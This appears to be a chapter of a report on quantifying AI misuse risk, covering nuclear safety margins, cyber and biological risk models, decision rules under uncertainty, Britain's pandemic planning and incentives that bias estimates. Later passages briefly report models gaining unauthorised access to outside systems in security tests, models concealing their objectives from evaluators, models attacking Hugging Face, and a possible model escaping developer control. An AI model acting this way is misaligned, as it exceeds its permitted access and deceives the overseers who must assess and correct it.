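### A nuclear rule that moved the caution to the end

American nuclear regulators found a way to keep a safety margin while showing how large it was. Under rules from the 1970s, reactor operators had to calculate what would happen if a pipe broke and the core lost its cooling water. They had to show, among other things, that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F. The rules also prescribed pessimistic inputs, such as 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the industry's standard figure.

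In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission amended its rule on emergency cooling to let operators use realistic calculations, as long as they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits. The Commission's guidance treated 95% as high enough. Operators could also keep using the prescribed method.

In a hypothetical example, an operator using the prescribed method calculates 2,150°F and passes, but nobody can tell how much of that figure comes from physics and how much from added caution. An operator using the realistic method reports a best estimate of 1,600°F and a 95% chance of staying below 1,900°F. The regulator can see that 1,900°F is 300 degrees below the limit, and someone who thinks 95% is too lax can ask for the 99% figure.

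Nuclear engineers could check their computer models against experiments, including deliberate losses of coolant in a small test reactor in Idaho. AI assessors cannot cause a wave of AI-assisted crime to test a forecast. They can still use the 1988 method, with realistic inputs and one visible margin at the end, but they should expect much wider ranges.

### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks

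The most detailed attempt so far comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from a test score to a statement such as "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

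For each kind, they first estimated yearly losses without significant help from AI, mostly from data on the years before criminals used AI widely. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between its machines, and estimated the chance that each step would work if the previous one had.

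They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from a cybersecurity benchmark. Nine security specialists did this for ransomware attacks on small companies. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest values they found plausible, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Each specialist gave 50 sets of estimates for that one scenario, then did a second round after a group discussion. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different specialists, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers.

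A computer combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value for every factor, taking all the values in each draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert puts both the number of successful attacks and the damage per attack at 1 unit, and another puts both at 10. Keeping each expert's answers together gives a loss of 1 or 100, with an average of 50.5. Mixing their answers gives 1, 10, 10 or 100, with an average of about 30, because it ignores that an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about the others. But keeping the answers together doesn't by itself capture the chance that a single expert is wrong about several factors for the same reason.

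In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss. The expected loss from amateur phishing increased most, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. No single factor explained all the increases, so a test that measured only the chance of success would miss part of the effect.

The expected loss fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that had been pulling up the average. Part of the fall therefore came from how they expressed uncertainty, so it doesn't establish that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

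The human specialists expected much larger increases for ransomware against small companies than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human answers had problems too. One specialist's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the baseline, apparently because the specialist had overlooked it.

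Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and the tenfold disagreement is reason enough to agree. Their models also assume that every attacker uses AI and has full access to its dangerous abilities, with no safeguards in the way. This is a worst-case assumption in an otherwise best-judgment estimate. It is reasonable for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. For a closed model, the results describe inherent risk, and the developer would still need to estimate how much of that risk its safeguards remove.

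The models are more useful for finding why people disagree. If two experts' totals differ tenfold, they can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about the damage, and look for data on that. The method also produces predictions that can be tested. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses hardly change, its makers will know something is wrong with it.

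Luca Righetti and John Halstead modelled biological risks in a similar way. They estimated how much the probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Their result depends heavily on how much AI helps people in a laboratory, which researchers can measure.

### One link, measured in a laboratory

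The best measurement available is Active Site's randomised trial, published in February 2026. In it, 5.2% of the novices with AI models finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Only four or five people in each group finished them, too few to reveal a moderate effect in either direction.

The researchers pooled the data on separate tasks and estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned, because they chose it after seeing the results.

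Applying the 1.4 to each of the three core tasks would make novices 2.7 times as likely to finish all of them, and applying the top of the interval would make them 18 times as likely. The uncertainty concerns a single quantity, the effect on a typical task, and if that effect is large, it will probably be large for all three tasks. This calculation therefore avoids the mistake of multiplying four independent worst cases. Still, 18 is too high if novices often manage any of the tasks unaided, since someone who already succeeds half the time can at most double her success rate. The trial also measured completion of all three tasks directly and found no increase. An assessor should report that result next to any multiplied figure.

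The participants used models from mid-2025. A model from late 2026 may help novices more, and the trial can't show by how much. The trial also covers only one step between capability and harm. It provides no evidence about how many people want to make a biological weapon, whether safeguards would stop them, or how many people would die if one succeeded.

### Writing the scenario and pricing it

Experiments and past losses can't help with events that have never happened. For these, Carpenter and colleagues propose "Dark Speculation", a method in which scenario writers and insurance underwriters work separately.

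Suppose the underwriters decide that a scenario would happen once in 200 years on average and cost $40 billion. Its expected loss is then $200 million a year. The decision-maker adds this to the figures for other scenarios and for catastrophes that have already occurred, publishes the total, and commissions another scenario. The scenarios must not overlap, or the total will count the same losses twice.

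Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on history and only casually considers what else might happen. If she accounts for 30% of the imagined risk, she will underestimate the loss from this one scenario by $140 million a year. Adding scenarios reduces that error, but it can't account for catastrophes nobody has imagined. People who have written many scenarios may also become too confident that they have covered everything.

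Having writers imagine the scenarios and underwriters estimate their likelihood keeps caution from being counted twice. The writers are supposed to think of something terrible, so they are badly placed to judge how likely it is. But if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the method can make things worse. Carpenter and colleagues show that an inflated estimate could then persuade a regulator to block an AI system, even though an analyst who ignored the scenario would have raised no alarm.

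The method therefore works only if the underwriters are good at judging rare events, and Carpenter and colleagues don't include the source of that skill in their mathematical model. Underwriters get little feedback to learn from, because they never see the true cost of an event that hasn't happened. They also need to know how broad a class of events to price. The chance of an attack somewhere in the country this decade might not be negligible, even if the chance of a similar attack on one street corner on one morning is practically zero.

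Detailed scenarios are most useful for studying safeguards, which SaferAI's cyber models leave out. Writers can describe the same catastrophe with and without a safeguard, and the underwriters can price both versions. The difference in price estimates what the safeguard is worth.

### Why developers use capability thresholds anyway

Most AI companies rely on capability thresholds instead of estimating harm in any of these ways. Murray and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk. A company that never estimates the risk can't work out how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they reduce it enough. Testing one ability at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. A model that is mediocre at both writing malicious software and deceiving people might still be able to carry out an attack that requires both.

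SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. SaferAI promotes its own method as the alternative, so it isn't a neutral critic, but anyone can check the companies' wording.

Safety engineers have a related objection. Companies increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for AI rest mostly on testers finding no dangerous behaviour in the finished model. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they justify their confidence mainly by the decisions they made to reduce risk throughout the design. A company that considers risk only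 when a model reaches a threshold has missed earlier chances to reduce it, for example by changing what the model learns in training.

Developers justify thresholds by pointing to what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". A company can test its own model before release, but it can't count the terrorists who might use it, and data on real harm would come only after the harm had happened. Thresholds also let staff agree on a safeguard without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, which is useful because expert estimates of even one well-studied crime can differ tenfold.

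But every threshold implies an estimate of risk. A company that applies stronger safeguards only when a model can "significantly help" a novice has implicitly judged that less help is tolerable. That judgment depends on how many novices would try to cause harm and how much damage they could do.

Companies could keep the thresholds and make those estimates explicit. They would decide how much expected harm they would accept, use a risk model to find the level of ability at which harm might exceed that amount, and then test for that level. The resulting threshold would be rough, so they should publish it as a range, along with the assumptions that affect it most. They would also need to recalculate the threshold when those assumptions change. If twice as many criminals take up AI-assisted fraud, or banks get better at stopping them, the right threshold changes even though the AI model is the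 same.

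## Choosing the estimate a decision should rest on

An assessor can honestly report a median, a mean, a 95th percentile and a reasonable worst case, but the decision-maker has to choose one to act on. For many decisions, simple arithmetic is enough to make that choice.

### The cost-loss rule

The cost-loss rule compares the cost of protection, C, which is paid whether or not the harm occurs, with the average loss from going without it. That average is p × L, where p is the probability of harm and L is the loss if it occurs. Protection is the cheaper choice on average when p is greater than C ÷ L. Meteorologists use the rule for decisions such as whether a fruit grower should heat an orchard on a night when frost is possible.

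In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that criminals might use to shut down a payment network. A year of extra monitoring would cost $20 million and prevent the $2 billion loss from such an attack. The developer should pay for the monitoring if the chance of an attack that year is above 1% ($20 million ÷ $2 billion).

The assessor thinks the probability is as likely to be above 0.5% as below it, with a 5% chance that it is above 4%, and she describes her uncertainty with a lognormal curve.

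| Figure (invented) | Chance of an attack | What a developer relying on it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | Save the money |
| Mean | 1.1% | Pay for monitoring, by a narrow margin |
| 95th percentile | 4% | Pay for monitoring without hesitation |

To get the mean, she first finds the standard deviation of the logarithm. Because 4% is eight times 0.5%, this is ln 8 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.26. The mean of a lognormal curve is the median multiplied by e raised to half the square of that standard deviation, which here gives 0.5% × 2.22, or 1.1%.

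The rule uses the mean. If 1,000 developers were in this position, with true probabilities distributed as the curve describes, about 11 would suffer an attack, at a total cost of about $22 billion. Monitoring for all 1,000 would cost $20 billion. Most would face a risk below 1%, but the 29% facing a higher risk would account for about three quarters of the losses.

So the width of the range can change the decision. If the 95th percentile were 3% and the median still 0.5%, the mean would fall to 0.9% and the developer should not spend the money. An assessor who reported only the median would report 0.5% in both cases.

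The developer could also pay to learn more before it decides. If a study could reveal the true probability, the developer would buy monitoring only when that probability was above 1%, and its average cost, counting both monitoring and attacks, would drop from $20 million to about $11 million. The study would be worth the difference, almost $9 million. No real study is that good, so this is an upper limit on what to spend on further testing.

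Anyone who follows the rule should expect to look foolish most of the time, because with a 1.1% chance of attack, about 99 in 100 developers would have come to no harm without the monitoring.

C should include the sales lost to delay and the cost of turning away legitimate users. L should include only the loss that the protection would prevent. Both depend on whose costs and losses are counted. A developer with only $500 million to lose would set its bar at 20 ÷ 500, or 4%, and would skip monitoring that the public would want it to buy. This is a good argument for regulation or compulsory insurance, and it doesn't require exaggerating the risk.

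### Ruin, irreversible harm and attackers who choose

Averages are a good guide for someone who will make many decisions and survive them all. A company that accepts a 1% chance of bankruptcy with every release has about a 40% chance of going bankrupt within 50 releases, however profitable the average release is.

Irreversible harm also takes away the chance to correct a mistake. A company that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them next month, but it can't take them back afterwards. If better evidence is on its way and waiting would do little harm, it can be right to wait even when going ahead today looks better on average.

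Navaie would demand stronger evidence for a safety claim the more severe and irreversible the failure would be if the claim were wrong. He wouldn't copy aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, because AI has no comparable accident statistics and its ways of failing are poorly defined. Somebody still has to decide how strong the evidence must be, because severity alone can justify any precaution. As L grows, the bar C ÷ L shrinks towards zero. A person who treats human extinction as an infinite loss would have to take every precaution with any chance of helping, including precautions that contradict each other.

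The average is the wrong estimate when an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose a company's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests on its website and 80% of those sent through its programming interface. If requests are split evenly, 10.5% get through on average. But an attacker who tries both routes will settle on the programming interface, where 20% get through. Against such an attacker, the right estimate is 20%, and money spent improving the website's filter is wasted.

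Attackers also adapt. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024) treats a scenario's probability as something that can change over time with the adversary and the technology. In its national risk register, the UK government looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because malicious risks can change much faster.

### Rules that need no probability

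Sometimes nobody can defend any probability, and an expert's Plausibility for a disaster is close to 1 because she knows so little. Decision theorists have rules for choosing in such cases. In another invented case, a developer has three options and does not know how likely its model is to prove dangerous. The figures are its profit or loss in millions of dollars.

| Option (invented) | If the model is harmless | If it is dangerous | Largest regret |
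|---|---|---|---|
| Release freely | +100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Release with safeguards | +70 | −50 | 50 |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −1,000, −50 and 0, so a developer following maximin doesn't release the model.

Regret is the gap between what you got and the best you could have had, given how things turned out. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the model is harmless, a developer that held it back has missed $100 million. If it is dangerous, a developer that released it with safeguards is $50 million worse off than if it had held back. Since 50 is the smallest figure in the last column, a developer following this rule releases with safeguards.

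Few people would live by maximin, because it ignores everything except the worst result. If the profit from a safeguarded release rose from $70 million to $70 billion, the developer would still have to hold the model back to avoid a possible loss of $50 million.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, made a broader case against worst-case reasoning in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Precautions also carry risks, so a rule against anything that might end in disaster would forbid many precautions too. A government that bans a model because it might help make a weapon also gives up any medicine the model might have helped find, and the worst case of going without that medicine is also bad. He also argued that people who picture a vivid disaster often stop asking how likely it is, which he called probability neglect.

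He still thinks maximin can be reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. The last condition depends on the cost of protection, so his position is closer to a cautious version of the cost-loss rule than to strict maximin.

A stranger fault of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody takes can change the choice between the others. Suppose the developer could also keep the model private and build a defensive product, losing $60 million if the model is harmless and making $100 million if it is dangerous. The best result with a dangerous model is now a gain of $100 million instead of 0. The largest regret rises to $150 million for a safeguarded release, stays at $100 million for no release, and is $160 million for the new product. The choice under minimax regret therefore changes from a safeguarded release to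 no release, even though the new product ranks below both.

Both rules also give a far-fetched possibility as much weight as a likely one. A developer can often avoid using these rules by asking how high the probability would have to be to change its decision. With the three original options, a safeguarded release has the best average result whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 3% and 58%. Experts who cannot agree on an exact figure might easily agree that it falls in that range.

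### Should governments assume the worst about AI?

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by two RAND researchers, begins with the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all of which overturned American strategy. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those forces might take. They expect AI to be even more disruptive, particularly if it leads to artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

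They ask national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans to AI events that could come this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term. They want the U.S. government to prepare for hard policy trade-offs and shifts in world power, and to start identifying practical steps that would reduce the risks and make the country more competitive. They write that some ideas that seem unnecessary today will look urgent in hindsight.

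The title is stronger than the argument. Chorev and Predd accept that nobody can be certain how AI will develop, and they address skeptics as well as enthusiasts. They want officials to think through the hardest cases in advance, which doesn't require believing those cases are likely.

This seems right, since planning takes few resources compared with improvising in a crisis. But the examples are all surprises that happened, and a fair account of the resources spent on preparing would include preparations for crises that never came.

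Critics of worst-case planning worry about what happens when officials do more than plan. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a cycle in which companies and commentators win attention with frightening predictions. These would do little damage as entertainment, but exaggerated fear can lead to bad policy, especially once officials base laws on it.

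Planning for the worst case can misdirect money. A government that spends $100 million to remove a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss gets an average benefit of $10 million. It might have prevented far more harm by spending the same sum on fighting ordinary AI-assisted fraud. Precautions can also keep a useful system from patients or teachers who would have benefited from it.

Fear of a rival may be more dangerous than fear of the technology. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* compares the American-Chinese rivalry with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear arms race of the Cold War, and calls both races self-fulfilling. The missile gap is the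 obvious cautionary example, although there is little evidence that American estimates drove Soviet building.

"Assume the worst" is therefore incomplete advice. A government that assumes the worst about China will want to build AI faster, but it will want to slow down if it also assumes the worst about its own models. Officials can't fully act on both assumptions, so they have to ask how likely each danger is and how responding to one would affect the other.

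Jake Sullivan, a former American national security adviser, and Tal Feldman made a more workable proposal in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, they want policymakers to pick a base case and then test each policy against more dangerous alternatives. Passages in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* explain why they distrust a single scenario. People who prioritize frontier innovation assume that breakthroughs will build on one another and that rivals will struggle to copy them. People who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite, and neither group usually acknowledges its assumptions.

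The British government has adopted a similar exercise. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes five versions of 2030, from a "slow burn" to a "take-off", which officials hope departments will use as a shared baseline. If a training programme for civil servants would be useful in all five, the government can start it now without predicting which one will happen, but if it would be useful only in the take-off, the case for it depends on how likely a take-off is.

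### Britain's reasonable worst case meets a pandemic

Britain had used reasonable worst cases for years before Covid-19 tested them. An internal method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published required whoever was responsible for a risk to describe one "challenging yet plausible" version of it, based on evidence such as intelligence reports, data or past events. Everyone used a severe version so that officials would not compare, for example, the best case for floods with the worst case for terrorism.

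*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found serious faults in how this worked. The government had only two scenarios for infectious disease. In this table, "casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other new infectious diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population as casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
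| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; half the population as casualties | 101–1,000 deaths; 2,000–10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; half the population as casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

Neither column describes a coronavirus that spreads across the whole country. The figures for other diseases came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The government's committee on dangerous pathogens had called an outbreak of that kind likely, but had warned that it could not suggest any estimate of likelihood or impact beyond that. The health department still based its scenario only on SARS, so planners were given a scenario in which a disease other than influenza would stay small.

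Hallett concluded that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that it was rational to plan for both scenarios. But she rejected the claim that Covid-19 was unforeseeable, because outbreaks of two other coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had already shown that a larger one was possible.

The two scenarios also made different assumptions about the response. The influenza figures left out countermeasures, while the 2019 figures for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. In the terms that AI assessors use, the government was comparing an inherent risk with a residual one, although the method was meant to make risks comparable. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, complained that planners took mass illness for granted and didn't plan to prevent it.

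The assessments also left out the harm that a response might do. In 2022 a government board noted that lockdown had partly caused a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, and that nobody had fully assessed this kind of risk. Hallett found too little attention to the people a pandemic would hit hardest, and a weak connection between the scenarios and what the country could do, such as large-scale contact tracing.

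Such figures are easy to misread. A briefing for Hancock when he took office in 2018 put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, while the 750,000 deaths were the estimate for a very severe one. A new minister could have concluded that there was a 3% chance each year of 750,000 deaths, a much more alarming risk.

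Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that compiled the assessments, defended the approach. She told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, that her staff didn't have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios, and that it was better to build general capabilities and adapt them. Her point about staff was reasonable, but adding one scenario for a fast-spreading disease other than influenza would have taken very little work compared with the harm its absence may have caused.

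Ministers failed in 2020 even though they had a severe enough scenario. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the disease, with a very significant loss of life. They still let February pass without urgency.

According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, Lord Sedwill, the cabinet secretary at the time, thought the government had concentrated on how likely the reasonable worst case was, and not enough on what was likely to happen. Ministers who hear that the worst case has, say, a 10% chance may relax, even though much of the other 90% may consist of epidemics nearly as bad. They needed a central forecast of illness and deaths under the policies they were following.

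Hallett recommended moving away from single reasonable worst cases towards a wider range of scenarios. According to Civil Service World, the government replied that planning shouldn't rest on a single scenario in isolation. The Cabinet Office has since broadened its influenza scenario to a more generic pandemic, which is no longer tied to one virus but is still a single scenario. The UK government now also says that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the 50% it assumes, and that it prepares for consequences common to many emergencies, such as the loss of essential services.

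AI doesn't fit neatly into the register. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government already listed AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department had a separate register of AI risks (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chronic risks are long-term challenges such as climate change, and the government assesses them differently from sudden emergencies. The guide to the July 2026 register still classes AI as a chronic risk and covers how it might worsen emergencies such as cyberattacks. That approach suits gradual change, but a model that suddenly escaped its developer's control would be an emergency, and planners need at least one scenario for it.

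### Which estimate for which decision

Contingency plans should rest on several reasonable worst cases that differ in kind. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national assessment in 2021, thought likelihood should carry less weight in setting priorities, and Hallett agreed. This is good advice for contingency plans. A developer needs to know who can shut a model down at night and whom to call if someone steals its weights, and working that out takes so little effort that even a small chance of needing the plan justifies it.

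To divide a budget among risks, a decision-maker needs to know the mean loss that each dollar would prevent, calculated in the same way for every risk. Comparing upper bounds would favour whichever risk was estimated using the most cautious assumptions. A reasonable worst case still helps to decide how much cash or insurance to hold, since a company that can cover its losses in an average year may not survive a terrible one.

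For safeguards, the assessor should start from the capability upper bound and the attacker's best route, because safeguards need to work against skilled attackers. The cost-loss rule then determines how much to spend, and it gives a company a principled way to set its cutoff for "cannot rule out". If the harm would cost $2 billion, a $2 million filter that would prevent it is worth having when the probability of that harm is above 0.1%. Suspending the product, at a cost of $200 million, makes sense only above 10%. A company that uses the same cutoff for every safeguard will buy too few cheap ones or too many expensive ones.

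Which estimate a company should use for a release decision depends mostly on whether it can reverse the release. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can release the model to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary, so a best judgment of the expected harm is usually enough to begin with. It should still have a reasonable worst case ready, because withdrawal won't undo harm that has already happened. If it releases the weights openly, it can't withdraw them, so it should use the upper bound.

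Legislators need the most complete set of estimates because a law binds people who disagree with it and may outlast the AI models it was written for. They can use a central estimate with its range to judge whether the law's ordinary burden is reasonable, and a reasonable worst case to judge whether it gives officials enough power in an emergency. They should also see an estimate of the harm the law might do, which British planners never had for lockdowns. When the evidence is weak, legislators can require developers to test and report now, and make stricter duties depend on specified results.

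### A specimen finding

The finding below uses the invented payment-network case and leaves the choice about monitoring to the developer.

> Our median estimate is a 0.5% chance that criminals will use this model to shut down a national payment network within a year of its release. We think there is a 90% chance that the true probability lies between 0.06% and 4%. The mean, which is the figure to use in a cost-loss comparison, is 1.1%. We expect such an attack to cost about $2 billion. Our reasonable worst case is an attack over a holiday weekend that stops payments for ten days and costs $9 billion, and we put the chance of a loss at least that large at 0.1%. We have low confidence in these figures because only two of our tests included people defending the network. We assume that the developer keeps its present filters, adds no extra monitoring and does not publish the weights, and that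 banks keep their present backups. We have added no safety margin. We would raise the median above 1% if the model broke into a defended test network without human help. We would lower it below 0.2% if the payment companies replaced the software that the model exploited in our tests. We will compare this forecast with events one year after release.

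## Checking an estimate for its author's interests

The payment-network finding is useful only if its author reported what she believed. Assessors have employers, funders and reputations, and any of these can make overestimating worse for them than underestimating, or the reverse. This can shift an estimate a long way even if nobody lies about the evidence.

### How an unequal penalty changes an estimate

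An assessor who believes a danger has a 20% chance of occurring does best by reporting 20% if her employer grades her with the Brier score. Suppose instead that her employer treats a missed danger as ten times worse than a false alarm. For example, her predecessor may have lost his job after an accident, while nobody has lost one over an unnecessary warning.

Let q be the probability she believes, p the probability she reports, and w the extra weight on a missed danger. The first line below is her expected penalty. The second sets its derivative to zero to find the report with the smallest penalty.

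> wq(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)p<sup>2</sup>
>
> wq(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, so p = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

If q is 0.2 and w is 10, her best report is 2 ÷ 2.8, or 71%. Reporting 71% instead of 20% cuts her expected penalty from 1.31 to 0.57, so she has a strong incentive to exaggerate. If her employer instead minds false alarms ten times as much as misses, w is 0.1 and her best report is 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4%.

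| What she believes | Best report if missed dangers count ten times | Best report if false alarms count ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 71% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 91% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 47% |

The weight multiplies the odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4 with a weight of 10, or 1 to 40 with a weight of 1/10. For rare events, this changes the reported probability almost tenfold in either direction. Two assessors who both believe 1% could report figures about ninety times apart. If the event is a rare catastrophe, nobody could tell from the outcome which of them had skewed the estimate.

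A reader who knew the weight could divide it out, but employers rarely state it, and the assessor may not realise that she is applying one. If one kind of error really is worse than the other, that should affect the decision-maker's threshold for action and not the probability.

An employer's staff can produce a similarly skewed estimate even if none of them adjusts a number to suit its interests. Suppose 100 researchers' estimates of a risk are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and everyone above 20% resigns in protest. The average among those who stay falls from 20% to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. At an organisation that mostly attracts people who are already worried, the average will shift upward.

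### Commercial reasons to describe more danger

Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, thinks AI companies have three reasons to talk up the dangers of their products. He said in New Delhi in autumn 2026 that fear brings publicity, convinces investors that the technology is powerful, and helps companies persuade governments to block free models that compete with theirs (NDTV Profit, 2026).

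The last of these is the easiest to check, because anyone can read a law to see whom it would burden. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and so spares small rivals. Anthropic has also campaigned for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, where several of the strongest free models come from. Both positions fit a sincere concern about safety, but the second also fits Ng's theory.

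Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason. Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The list of risks takes up 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The list has more than four times as many words as Meta's, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

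Several news reports quoted Anthropic's phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the full statement was more guarded. Anthropic told investors that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns about such risks (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*). In the passages that the press quoted, Anthropic gave no probability for this worst imaginable outcome.

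American law lets shareholders sue over a registration statement that omits an important fact, while a company loses little by listing a hazard that never materialises. The lawyers who draft these documents therefore have much more reason to avoid missing a risk than to avoid listing too many. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public.

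Readers still complained that Anthropic had admitted too little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wanted a second document covering the risks to people other than investors. Lawyers write a prospectus to inform investors and protect the company, so it's a poor guide to how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

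The specific admissions are better evidence. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, as Mills reported. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also wrote that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives. Nolan adds that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That range is better evidence of what he believes than the 93 pages are.

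### Are warnings of extinction a sales pitch?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%.

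Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends it to. He thinks companies heading for trillion-dollar share offerings need to look as though they own the most powerful technology in history, and that people will assume an AI capable of ending civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as answering emails.

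Richard Seymour makes a more political version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he thinks the companies use the danger as an excuse for building the technology, since each can claim that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he also argues that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had given them tools and relaxed their restrictions. Talk of a rebellion, in his view, made the models look more powerful than they were.

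Seymour also argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own, so it can't want to escape or to harm anyone. If he is right, any warning that depends on models wanting things is wrong, whatever the motives behind it. But a machine can do damage without wanting to, and Hugging Face had to deal with a real break-in whether or not models have goals.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejected all the marketing theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the founders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

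For the first point, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This is good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the worry, but it doesn't show that the worry is correct. Researchers may gain prestige when people think their field could decide the fate of the world, and worried researchers may be more likely to answer the survey.

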